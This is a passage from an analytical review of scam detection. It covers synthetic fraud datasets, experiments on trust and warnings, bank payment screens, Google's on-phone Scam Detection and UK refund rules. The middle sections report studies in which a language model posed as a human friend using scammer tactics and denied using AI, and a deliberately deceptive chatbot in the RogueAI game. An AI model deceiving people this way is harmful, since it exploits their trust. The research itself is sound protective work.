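Researchers also use generated conversations as training data. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind EARS, describe the largest of these collections in *TeleAntiFraud-28k*. It contains 28,511 samples from Chinese phone calls, all in synthetic speech. Some are real calls that software transcribed and then read out in new voices. A language model wrote others in imitation of the real transcripts. For the rest, one model played the caller and another the person called, while a third kept the call on topic and could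 end it.

The researchers trained Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes speech as input, to classify calls as fraudulent or normal. Training raised its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, from 58.5 to 84.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.3 from transcripts without such training, but it had written the dataset's reference reasoning and conclusions, which may have helped it. GPT-4o scored 50.0.

A model that labelled every test call a fraud would have scored about 36 by the same formula. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 14.6, which is hard to explain by bad judgement alone. The scoring software extracted answers by matching a set format, so some untrained models may have lost points for formatting their answers incorrectly. Part of the trained model's gain could therefore have come from learning the format.

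Another problem with training on generated scams is that a detector may learn the generator's style. If a language model writes all the scams and people write all the honest conversations, a detector could get a nearly perfect score by recognising phrases the model often uses. It would then miss a scammer who types his own messages, and flag an honest person who uses ChatGPT to improve her English.

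Kumarage and colleagues had the same model write both kinds of conversation, which removes the most obvious version of this shortcut. The instructions can still leave traces in the text. Yang and colleagues found that some of their generated frauds came with a warning that the message was a simulation, or with blanks such as "[Your University Name]". They removed these so that models could not identify a fraud by its blanks. Waibl and colleagues had another language model paraphrase their synthetic samples to hide patterns typical of the original generator. Paraphrasing changes the wording, but a detector can still learn the plot if every generated scam follows the same one.

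Testing a detector on a second dataset doesn't help if the same model wrote both datasets. Hossain and colleagues used four collections of artificial phone dialogues, at least two of which came from Llama 3 70B. A detector trained on one of those and tested on the other would see new conversations written by the same model.

Generated scams may also be tidier than real ones. In a sample conversation from Yuan and colleagues, the scammer greets the victim again in nearly every message. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested phone-scam detection on real Chinese calls and on synthetic ones with suspicious keywords deliberately inserted. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) offers 3,201 generated conversations aimed at older people, but says they may not capture the emotions of actual elderly victims. The neural networks trained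 on these conversations also *overfitted*, meaning they learned details of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones.

People find generated scams believable. In *ScamAgents* (2025), human raters gave 50 generated calls an average of 3.4 for plausibility and 3.6 for persuasiveness, compared with 3.6 and 3.9 for 50 real ones. But conversations that convince people can still contain patterns that software would learn to detect from a few hundred examples.

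Adnan and colleagues' results allow a small comparison between real and generated scams. ChatGPT wrote the 18 generated scams in the second test to be difficult, but the detector caught all of them, along with 108 of the 110 real ones, so the generated scams were at least no harder to detect. The researchers prompted the detector instead of training it, so it couldn't learn a generator's style from labelled examples, and the result doesn't show whether a trained detector would.

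To find out, researchers would have to train a detector only on generated conversations and score it on real ones. None of these studies reports such a score. *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026) trained small language models on 600 synthetic dialogues and tested them on 40 held-out dialogues from the same dataset. TeleAntiFraud-28k comes closest, because its public version puts the re-voiced real calls only in the test set. But Ma, Wang and colleagues say they trained their own model on both real and synthetic data, and they give one score for the whole test set, with no separate score for the calls by real fraudsters.

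## Experiments on trust, suspicion and warnings

Unlike a Diplomacy player, someone chatting with a new friend usually doesn't expect lies, and may defend the friend if anyone suggests a scam. A detector can therefore identify a scam correctly and still fail to protect the victim, who may not believe the warning. Researchers have tested how readily people trust a stranger when they have no reason for suspicion, how well they judge honesty once they know someone may be lying, and how they respond to warnings.

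### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Both partners followed a plan for building trust that drew on scammers' playbooks. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was a language model. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

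Afterwards, the volunteers filled in standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the model more (p = 0.007, meaning that a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if they trusted both equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the sense of connection, but it was small enough to be due to chance for reliability. Volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model.

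On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) installed the productivity app the model recommended, and four (18%) installed the puzzle game the human recommended. Some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The numbers are also small. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who installed the game also installed the productivity app, and 18% of the time if none of them did.

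Most volunteers came from a university community, and the rules required them to keep chatting, whereas a real target can stop replying. Nobody had money at stake. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, so the result doesn't show that a model would outperform a professional scammer. Still, a week of friendly messages persuaded a fair number of people to install software for a stranger, which is what the stranger in the Jason conversation was trying to do on day 12.

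The volunteers' doubts are more informative about detection. A few suspected at some point that they were talking to an AI, usually because it knew so much. One asked the partner directly whether he was using AI to write his replies, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the model forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, volunteers accepted a simple excuse about being forgetful.

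The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. Guessing would have given about 11. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret old oddities once they know the answer, but the volunteers must have had useful evidence to choose so well. They had lacked a reason to use it until the announcement, which turned an ordinary friendship into something like a hidden-role game, with two partners and exactly one AI. A scam victim gets no such announcement, and also has the harder task of recognizing that a new friend is a thief rather than a machine.

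### A call from the payroll office

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports an older experiment in which the targets didn't know they were in a study. In 2017, with approval from an ethics board, the researchers phoned 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University. A recorded voice announced a problem or a reward involving tax or pay and asked the listener to press 1. It then asked for the last four digits of their social security number. The researchers tried ten versions of the call on 300 people each.

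Of the 256 people who pressed 1, more than half entered at least one digit (148 people, or 4.9% overall). The researchers didn't record which digits, and some people said they had entered made-up ones. After excluding 37 who said the call had not convinced them, the researchers counted 3.7% as possibly tricked. Most of the calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message was probably much higher.

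The caller's supposed identity made the biggest difference. Two versions of the call supposedly from the US tax agency tricked 3 people out of 600, while two supposedly from "W-2 Administration", an invented university office named after an American tax form, tricked 39. The university calls also came from a local number and the tax calls from a Washington one, which may explain part of the gap. But among calls from local numbers, a tax threat tricked only 6 people out of 300, while a payroll threat tricked 21. People were evidently more willing to believe an office that sounded like part of their own workplace.

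A recording can't answer questions or spend weeks building trust, so the experiment resembles a short lure more than a romance-baiting scam. Its targets also had an institution that could warn them, which someone on a dating app lacks. The university's journalism school spotted the calls in under three hours and later emailed its staff a warning.

### Looking for a liar

Telling people to be suspicious isn't enough to protect them from scams, because they can struggle to identify deception even when they expect it. In *RogueAI*, visitors to an Italian science festival knew that one of their two chatbots was deceptive, and could ask each one four questions before choosing which to shut off. They chose correctly only 56.6% of the time.

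The players' tactics did little good. Those who accused a chatbot directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, though that gap could just about be due to chance. An accusation lets a liar make a convincing denial. Asking about details such as timestamps didn't help either, perhaps because both chatbots knew the facts of the case.

The deceptive chatbot's manner did differ detectably from the honest one's. It asked questions back three times as often, and it hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the honest chatbot. A simple statistical classifier that used such features identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of sessions. Even choosing whichever chatbot used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. The classifier had an advantage over the players because it was trained on other sessions with the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same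 three stories. The cues would also be less useful for detecting a romance-baiting scam, where the scammer asks about the target's job and family just as an interested stranger would.

Suspicious people also misjudge harmless conversations. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 people to judge 12 conversations without software to help them. They recognised scams 73.5% of the time but correctly identified harmless conversations as harmless only 49.5% of the time. Across all the conversations, more than a fifth of the answers were "not sure".

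The same participants chose what they would do when a conversation involved pressure, secrecy or an urgent payment. Seventeen picked a risky response, such as paying quickly or keeping the matter secret. Those 17 had judged the 12 conversations about as accurately as everyone else (about 62% against 61%). The group is small, but the result suggests that people who can spot a scam in someone else's messages won't necessarily respond safely to one in their own.

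AI agents that browse and buy things for users have a similar weakness. In *ScamWorld* (2026), such agents identified 97% of scam websites when asked directly, but stopped and reported a suspicious site in only 75% of their tasks. When researchers added a one-sentence warning to the user's request that some websites may be scams, detection rose by 25 percentage points in the three models they tested, while completion of legitimate tasks fell by three points. These results are for software, but banks have tried similar warnings on their customers.

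### Warnings at the moment of payment

The largest trial here used a simulated banking app. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, gave British adults three payments to consider: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent, and participants earned rewards for refusing it and paying the other two. The analysis covers the 8,958 people who completed all three.

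The researchers varied the app in three ways. Some versions added text that emphasised how much money the user could lose. Others added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. A third change limited most warnings to payments that looked risky.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraud | Paid genuine requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
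| Ordinary warnings plus buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | no clear change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, plus buttons | 4% | 50% |

The added text reduced fraudulent payments by only about a fifth, from 22% to 18%. It had no effect on payments of the fake tax bill, perhaps because people feared prosecution more than losing money. When the fraud was the third payment instead of the first, the text no longer made a significant difference.

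The buttons worked much better, and their effect lasted. Among people who encountered the fraud last, the best version cut fraudulent payments from 18% to 1%. The buttons may have helped by giving doubtful customers something easy to do. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the chance to delay, because the same versions also made it easier to cancel or call the bank.

These effects are probably larger than a bank would see. Akesson and colleagues told participants that some requests might be fraudulent, and put tell-tale signs in the fraudulent ones. Even with the ordinary app, participants left 43% of the genuine requests unpaid, so they were already wary. They also had no friend or "bank investigator" on the phone urging them to ignore the warning.

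The number of genuine payments interrupted for each fraud prevented depends heavily on the base rate of fraud. One payment in three was fraudulent in the trial, compared with about one in 10,000 in the Irish payment figures. If a bank used the best version of the screen on 10,000 ordinary payments and it worked as well as in the trial, it would prevent 0.18 frauds on average and interrupt about 700 genuine payments, or nearly 4,000 for each fraud prevented. Akesson and colleagues consider their estimate of the harm to genuine payments an upper limit because their participants were unusually wary, and some of the interrupted customers would pay later. Even so, a bank would have reason to reserve the screen for payments that already look suspicious.

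Figures from real banks are harder to interpret. Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments* reports that, over two months, National Australia Bank customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after receiving alerts. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that money was going to scammers, or how much they later sent by another route.

A larger change in Britain also reduced losses. In October 2024, new rules began to require banks to refund victims tricked into making transfers. According to Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, losses from such scams over Faster Payments, an instant-transfer system, then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The rules gave banks a reason to prevent fraud by any means, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of warnings, delays or questions.

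In a British survey for the fraud-prevention company Tunic Pay, reported by The Paypers, 75% of customers thought that holding a payment for up to 72 hours was ineffective, and 73% thought the same of having to call the bank. Only 33% said they read fraud warnings before paying. Most respondents weren't being scammed at the time, so their opinions are weak evidence of how many scams a delay would stop.

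A delay should work best against scams that depend on haste, such as one in which a fake bank employee insists that the customer's savings are in immediate danger. A romance-baiting scammer can wait. The stranger kept writing to Jason for 16 days after failing to get him to install the trading app, so a three-day hold on a payment would have been a minor nuisance. The hold could still help if the victim used the time to talk to a relative, or the bank used it to investigate the recipient.

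### Warnings during the conversation

Victims may want to get the transaction over with by the time they reach the payment screen. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the UK's payments regulator, notes that some people are psychologically committed by then. It suggests placing some warnings earlier, in the marketplace or messaging app where the fraud begins.

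*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings given earlier in a call on 98 people in South Korea. Participants listened to a simulated call from someone claiming to be a prosecutor, knowing the caller might be genuine or a scammer. One group received no warnings. Another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. For a third group, a language model predicted at every stage what the caller would say next. Participants rated how suspicious they were as the call went on.

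| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Warnings at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a fake criminal case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Explains the listener's alleged role | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

In all three groups, suspicion fell as the story developed and jumped when the caller asked about money. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between one warning and none, and concluded that repeated, explanatory warnings work better. Their averages only weakly support this conclusion. The one-warning group heard the same thing as the no-warning group until the fourth stage, so the first three stages couldn't show any benefit from the warning. At the last stage, the one-warning group was 1.2 points more suspicious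 than the no-warning group and only 0.1 points less suspicious than the group warned throughout.

The experiment also did not include a genuine call, so a warning system that made people suspicious of every prosecutor would have scored just as well. Participants reported their suspicion but did not have to act on it, so the experiment does not show how many would have hung up.

Adnan and colleagues did ask participants what they would do. Their software explains in plain language why a conversation looks like a scam and recommends what to do next. It is one of the closest things so far to a chatbot that talks people out of a scam. Forty-five people used it on several conversations, and they chose a safe action after 86.7% of its 270 scam warnings.

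In the researchers' other study, by comparison, 83% of people chose the safe response to a pressured situation with no software to help them. The questions differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but without a control group it is unclear how much the warnings added. Participants' trust in the system also rose after one session, and no one's rating fell. Adnan and colleagues find this uniformity suspicious, since people may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

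The people who rejected a warning matter most. Participants disagreed with 33 of the 270 scam warnings, and in seven of those cases they said they would carry on until the signs became more obvious. They were reading other people's conversations and had no friendship or money to lose. A victim who has talked to someone every day for two months would presumably be more reluctant to accept a warning, and might want to argue with it. The study didn't test whether a chatbot could persuade someone who argued back.

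### When the scammer answers back

The scammers in these warning trials were fixed scripts, so unlike real scammers, they couldn't respond to the warning. Kim and colleagues give the example of a caller who counters a "fake prosecutor" alert with forged court documents and further legal threats. The scammer can explain away the alert, much as the model in the seven-day study explained away its mistakes.

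Scammers may also prepare victims for the bank's questions. They might tell a victim to say a transfer is for building work, or warn the victim that bank staff will try to block a profitable investment out of self-interest. A victim who believes this may lie to the bank willingly, thinking the lie protects their savings or their relationship.

Scammers can make a bank's questions useless by coaching their victims. Suppose a bank has flagged 1,000 payments, of which 100 are scams, and asks each customer what the money is for. Without coaching, 60% of victims give an answer that reveals the scam, and 5% of honest customers give an answer that sounds wrong, so the bank stops 60 scams and 45 genuine payments. If the scammers have coached every victim to give a convincing answer, the bank stops no scams but still stops 45 genuine payments. Scams then make up a slightly larger share of the approved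 payments than of the original 1,000, yet the bank's staff may feel more confident about the payments they approved.

A bank might expose some coaching by asking customers whether anyone has told them what to say, but a scammer can prepare the victim for that question too. Evidence that doesn't depend on the victim's story, such as the recipient's history, is harder for a scammer to counter through coaching. It also gives the customer a fact to explain, whereas they could simply reject the bank's opinion. For the same reason, a detector that analyzes the chat between scammer and victim may be more useful to a bank than one that uses only what the customer says, provided the victim has agreed to share the messages.

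### A few precise warnings or many mild ones

People start ignoring warnings that appear too often or are usually wrong, which is called alarm fatigue. Axiom Economics describes customers dismissing familiar warnings through something like muscle memory, and argues for removing warnings from low-risk payments. Results from the simulated banking app give this some support. The effect of the text about losses faded within three payments, and limiting most warnings to risky payments increased the share of genuine requests that people paid.

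The British consumer group Which? found in *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* that banks were citing ignored warnings to refuse refunds under a voluntary code that began in 2019. Those banks had a reason to warn every customer, even if the warnings did little to help. The compulsory refunds introduced in 2024 give banks more reason to care whether warnings work.

Precision is hard to achieve in ordinary conversations. Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 honest conversations that opened like scams, such as with a message to a wrong number or a recruiter's approach, and their detector flagged five. If one in 100 such conversations were a scam, only about 13% of the detector's warnings would be correct, even if it caught 98% of scams, as it did in their main test. CTRL-D's designers hoped its alerts would make Diplomacy players pause. It made far fewer false alarms but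 missed three-quarters of the lies.

Whether more false alarms are worth tolerating depends on how quickly they make people ignore warnings. Imagine 1,000 conversations with strangers, ten of them scams. A strict detector flags five scams and five honest conversations, and half of the warned victims listen, so it saves 2.5 people on average. A looser detector flags nine scams and 90 honest conversations, so only one in 11 of its warnings is correct. It saves more people than the strict detector only if at least 28% of the warned victims still listen.

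Akesson and colleagues tested the effect of false alarms by having some versions of the app misclassify genuine payments as risky. These errors didn't noticeably change how many people made the fraudulent payment, and they reduced genuine payments by only about three percentage points. That is encouraging for the looser detector, but the experiment covered only three payments in one sitting, so it couldn't test whether people would grow bored of a warning they saw every week for a year.

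The argument for milder, more frequent signals is strongest for slow scams. In the first weeks, the evidence rarely justifies telling someone that their new friend is a criminal, but it may justify a small note that the friend has moved the conversation to another app and begun to discuss investments. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) argues that one-off warnings that interrupt the user do little to help people understand how risk builds up over a conversation. A running record of such notes could show them this and leave the final judgement to them.

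Mild signals have their own risks. A user may learn to ignore them, or take their absence as proof that a friend is genuine. If anyone who installs the software can see the signals, scammers can also rehearse until their scripts produce none. In Adnan and colleagues' unaided test, people recognized only half of the harmless conversations as harmless, so frequent hints could spoil many honest friendships.

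The best arrangement may be to keep early signals factual and interrupt only when outside evidence also makes a request or payment suspicious. To test this, researchers could randomise warnings among people using their own messaging and banking apps, then track both the money they lose and the honest payments and friendships they abandon. The trial would need to be very large because few participants would meet a scammer while it was running. Akesson and colleagues estimate that even a trial limited to payments might need many millions of participants.

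## Scam detectors in phones, messaging apps and banks

Google has already built scam detectors into phones and its messaging app. British banks screen payments, and rules require them to refund many of the victims they fail to protect.

### Google's three detectors

Google uses the name Scam Detection for three detectors, each with a different input.

| | Phone calls | Google Messages | Other chat apps |
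|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Live audio | Text messages | Notifications of new messages |
| Main exclusion | Saved contacts | Saved contacts | Anything read inside the open app |
| Default setting | Off | On | On |
| Where the model runs | On the phone | On the phone, with a cloud option from October 2026 | On the phone |

*New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* (Google, March 2025) describes detectors for calls and messages, designed for scams that begin harmlessly and turn dangerous later. For calls, the software analyses the conversation only after identifying the call as a possible scam. If the caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a noise, vibrates and shows a warning. It doesn't store the audio or a transcript, or send either to Google. It beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards so that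 the other person knows the feature is on.

Call detection works on the Pixel 6 and later phones in the United States, and on the Pixel 9 and later in 12 other countries, including the UK, India and Japan, according to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*. The newer Pixels use Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on a phone, and the older ones use simpler models. In 2026 Google extended the feature to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the US, according to its announcement *Staying One Step Ahead*, though the help page still describes it as exclusive to Pixels. *Scam Detection could be coming to Galaxy S27* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Samsung's Galaxy Z8 folding phones support it too.

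Scam detection in Google Messages now covers more than 20 countries. On the newest high-end phones in the US, Canada and the UK, it uses Gemini to look for fake job offers and romance baiting. Google says these scams need a more capable model because they "rely on gradual manipulation and don't present typical warning signs".

The third detector covers the apps that long scams usually move to. It launched on Pixel phones in the United States in November 2025 (Android Authority, *Pixel phones are now snitching on scammers in your chat apps*, 2025). In October 2026 Google announced that it would extend the feature to other brands, including Motorola, OnePlus and Xiaomi (Simons, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*, 2026). The detector works despite WhatsApp's encryption because it runs on the phone. However, it gives no warnings while the user is in the app (Google,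 *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*). It also misses the victim's replies, because it reads notifications, which contain only incoming messages.

Ignoring saved contacts should prevent many false alarms, since most honest conversations are with people the user knows. However, someone who has been chatting with a stranger for a week may well save the number. Google Messages would then stop checking the conversation, perhaps a month before the stranger first mentions an investment. The chat-app detector has a similar problem. When a user marks a message "Not a scam", Google turns detection off for that conversation for a while, so a trusting victim can disable it by dismissing the first correct warning.

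### One alert in two tries

Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature*, published on 23 November 2024, describes a journalist's test of call detection while it was in beta in the United States. At first, the software did not analyse a call from an unfamiliar ordinary number or one from Google Voice, an internet phone service. It switched on only when the caller hid his number.

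A colleague then tried three scams. He posed as the journalist's bank, offered a $500 prize in exchange for $200 in gift cards, and asked for a wire transfer to a foreign bank. The phone gave no alert for any of them, nor did it give one when the journalist slowly read out his social security number.

Google then supplied a script that it was sure would trigger the alert, and the script worked on one of two tries. On the other, the phone cut off part of what the caller said, and no warning had appeared by the time the journalist gave the caller credit card details.

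Google told the journalist that it wanted the alert to sound only when there was little doubt, because people would start to ignore frequent false alarms. CTRL-D made the same tradeoff in Diplomacy. The journalist concluded that his colleague hadn't been a realistic enough scammer. He may be right, but many real scammers are unconvincing too, and asking for gift cards in return for a prize is a well-known trick.

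The test is far too small to estimate how often the detector works, since one success in two tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. It is more useful for showing that the software must first choose to analyse a call and then recognise it as a scam before the user gets a warning. If the software analysed half of all scam calls and recognised 60% of those, it would catch only 30% of scam calls, although a laboratory test of the second step alone would give a recall of 60%.

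The 2024 result is poor evidence about the current version because the product has changed a good deal in the two years since. Google has expanded it from one country to 13 and made Gemini Nano the standard model on newer Pixels, after finding in its own tests that Gemini Nano outperformed the smaller models. On its help page, Google no longer calls the feature a beta, though it warns that detection "is not 100% accurate".

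### Ten billion warnings and blocks

Google's announcements and help pages for Scam Detection give no precision, recall or false positive rate. Instead, Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek say in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (2025) that Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month.

This figure counts every time Android blocked a call or message, or warned a user about possible spam or a possible scam. Two systems could each flag 10 billion items and differ greatly in accuracy. If the first is right about 9.5 billion and misses another 0.5 billion scams, its precision and recall are both 95%. If the second is right about 4 billion and misses 16 billion, its precision is 40% and its recall is 20%. A company with a worse detector could even advertise a higher total, because every false alarm adds to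 the count.

The total also combines scams with ordinary spam, and automatic blocks with warnings given during a conversation. An insurance robocall campaign that rings a million phones could add a million to it. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the 10 billion came from Scam Detection.

Farafonova and colleagues also report a survey of 5,100 smartphone users in the US, Brazil and India, which Google ran with the polling company YouGov. Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. Android's filters may work better, or scammers may send more texts to iPhone owners. Respondents could also report only the scams they recognised, so someone in the third week of a romance-baiting scam might truthfully answer that they had received none.

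Google paid Leviathan Security Group to compare phones, and Leviathan gave the Pixel 10 Pro 31 points out of 33 and the iPhone 17 Pro 23.25. The scores Google published are for built-in security features and do not show how often any of those features misses scams or raises false alarms.

Apple strengthened spam filtering and phishing protection in iOS 26, according to *Google Fights $1B Text Scam Surge With New Anti-Phishing Protections* (Captain, 2025). Samsung has added AI call screening to its phones (Sholtz, 2026, *These Android Phones Have Built-In Spam Call Protection That Actually Works*). A filter that blocks suspicious messages can be very effective against parcel-fee texts, but may do little about a scam that begins with a stranger saying hello.

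Google could estimate precision from the share of alerts that users dismiss as "Not a scam", if users agreed to report these dismissals. The estimate would be too low wherever victims dismissed correct warnings. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires finding the scams that produced no alert. One option would be to ask people who claim a scam refund from their bank whether their phone had warned them. If 200 of 1,000 had received a warning in time, recall among these victims would be 20%. This would miss everyone who heeded a warning and so lost no money.

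### Keeping the analysis on the phone

Nearly everyone whose conversations a detector checks is honest, and the person at the other end may never have agreed to the checks. Messages between new partners can reveal their health, their politics and much else. If the analysis stays on the phone, the company never receives those messages, so it can't leak them, use them for advertising or hand them to a government.

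The main drawback of running a detector on a phone is that the model has to be small. Google found that Gemini Nano beat models smaller than itself, which suggests that larger models detect scams better, and the models that run in data centres are far larger. The newest detectors also need recent and expensive phones, which many of the people scammers target don't have.

When a user reports a conversation in Google Messages, Google receives the sender's details and the recent messages. But a victim who thinks she is in a relationship doesn't report it, so Google learns least about the scams its detector is worst at catching. Because unreported conversations stay on the phone, Google also can't notice when one account is sending the same affectionate messages to 50 people.

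In October 2026 Google announced an optional setting in Google Messages, "Enhanced protection", that sends the context of messages from unknown senders to larger Gemini models in the cloud (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). Google says that the system, called Private AI Compute, encrypts the data and processes it in a sealed space that even Google can't access. If that is right, users get a better model and give up little privacy. But they have to trust that the system works as described, whereas when detection runs on the phone, outside researchers can check fairly easily whether messages are being sent anywhere.

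The start-up OnGuardAI launched an app in the US in August 2026 that uses call forwarding to monitor calls. When the app detects signs of fraud, it texts both the user and a relative. The company says it keeps no recordings or transcripts. *OnGuardAI launches app to flag scam calls in real time* (2026) gives no error rate for the app. Involving a relative could help when the victim trusts the caller too much to believe a warning, but it reduces the user's privacy, since a false alarm about an embarrassing call also goes to the relative.

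### What banks know about a payment

A bank knows the payee, the amount and the customer's usual behaviour. If Nora, the woman in the earlier example, sent Leo's trading platform $300, her bank could check whether she had paid that account before. If she later sent $20,000, it could also see that she had just emptied her savings or taken out a loan.

Scammers often collect payments through a *mule account*, a bank account that someone opens or lends to them to move stolen money. Such an account may be new, receive money from several strangers and send it on within minutes. The receiving bank can notice this pattern even if each victim's bank sees nothing unusual in its customer's payment.

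Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, describes what banks and other payment firms have done about APP scams since 2023. An authorised push payment (APP) is a transfer that the customer makes personally, rather than one made by a thief with stolen details. Some firms have replaced fixed limits on the amount with software that takes account of the type of scam, the value of the payment and the risk to the customer. They have also added payment delays, checks on whether the payee's name matches the account, and monitoring of incoming money.

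For the riskiest payments, specialist staff talk to the customer directly, which firms call "breaking the spell". The bank can analyse these conversations, though scammers coach their victims for them. EARS, the system for identifying scam types, was built for such calls.

Banks have to act before the money leaves the victim's account. Victims' banks recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and in 72% of claims they recovered nothing. Sharing information between banks could help them act sooner, but firms told Frontier Economics that real-time sharing was still limited. Sharing becomes useful only once most firms take part, small firms face high costs, and attempts to make it compulsory have stalled.

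One firm said that after it introduced new machine-learning models, payment holds and clearer warnings, its losses were about half of what it had forecast. This is encouraging but doesn't measure the models' accuracy, because the forecast may have been too high and the firm changed several things at once. Frontier Economics has data on how much scam money gets through at each firm, which is more than Google publishes. But this measures only the scams that banks miss, so a bank could reduce it to zero by blocking every payment.

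### Combining the phone's evidence with the bank's

Google already combines some evidence from the phone and the banking app. It says it shows a warning when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number. The user can end the call with one tap, or must wait 30 seconds before continuing. The software doesn't need to analyze the conversation, because few honest callers want to watch a stranger use a banking app.

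Google says a British trial helped thousands of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. Like the 10 billion, this is only a count. Working out how many scams the warning stopped would require knowing how many people saw it, how many of their callers were honest, and how many victims waited out the 30 seconds and paid.

Two other features check who is calling instead of what they say. In the first, the phone checks with a participating bank's app whether the bank placed the call, and hangs up if it didn't. *Your Google Pixel Is Getting Smarter At Detecting Scam Calls* (Bradley, 2026) describes the second, which detects impersonation of friends and relatives. When a saved contact calls, their phone sends a silent confirmation. If none arrives, the user's phone checks whether the contact's phone is making a call, and warns the user if it isn't. Both people must use Google's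 phone app.

These checks provide a record that contradicts the caller's claim, much like the written orders in Diplomacy. They work only when the scammer impersonates someone whose phone or bank can be checked. Leo doesn't claim to be anyone Nora already knows, so there is no phone or bank to check.

For a scam like his, the phone and the bank could each calculate a risk score and combine the two scores. As an invented example, suppose the bank's alarm catches 60% of scam payments and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, while an alarm based on the conversation catches 50% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows.

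| Rule | Scams caught | Honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's alarm alone | 60% | 2% |
| Conversation alarm alone | 50% | 5% |
| Either alarm | 80% | 6.9% |
| Both alarms | 30% | 0.1% |

A bank could ask the customer a question if either alarm went off, and hold the payment only if both did. This would suit the low base rate of scams, because holding a genuine payment does more harm than asking an unnecessary question. The gain would be smaller if both alarms flagged the same honest customers.

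With the customer's permission, the phone could send the bank a single score, or just a note that it had shown a scam warning that week, without sharing any messages. Even that would reveal something private, and the bank might later cite the ignored warning to refuse a refund. To measure the benefit, a bank and a phone maker would have to compare the bank's data alone, the conversation score alone, and the two together on the same payments, at the same false positive rate.

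### Who pays for a missed scam

The British refund rules that began in October 2024 cover transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. Firms may deduct an excess of up to £100, and they can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half of the refund, so on a £2,000 scam with the full excess deducted, each pays £950.

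The split matters because receiving banks previously had little financial reason to look for mule accounts. Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the policy cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Frontier takes this as evidence that the incentive worked. Part of the difference may be chance, since firms that have an unusually bad year tend to have a more normal one next. But several firms said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest in better controls.

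Victims got back 65% of the money they lost, up from 54% before the policy. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure, 88%, for the 18 months to March 2026, but that covers only claims the firms had accepted as reimbursable, whereas the 65% covers all confirmed losses to these scams.

Some people feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The policy had probably changed few people's behaviour, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about it. Firms also rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is limited evidence that customers were careful, because firms told Frontier Economics that this exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless.

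It is less clear whether fraud is still falling. The 21% fall reported by Frontier Economics covers payments made in the first year of the policy. UK Finance (2026) replied that authorised payment fraud had risen by 19% in 2025. Frontier Economics counts a loss in the year the victim paid, while UK Finance counts it in the year the bank closed the claim, so a 2023 payment to a fake investment firm can appear in UK Finance's 2025 figures. When Frontier Economics counted by claim date and left out investment scams, its figures agreed with UK Finance's.

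That explanation works less well for 2026. In the first half of the year, authorised fraud losses rose 22% to £316 million and cases rose 25%, according to UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice as soon as the goods don't arrive, so most of the extra cases are probably recent. But UK Finance's figures include international payments and other payments outside the refund rules, and the regulator says the number of claims under those rules is steady.

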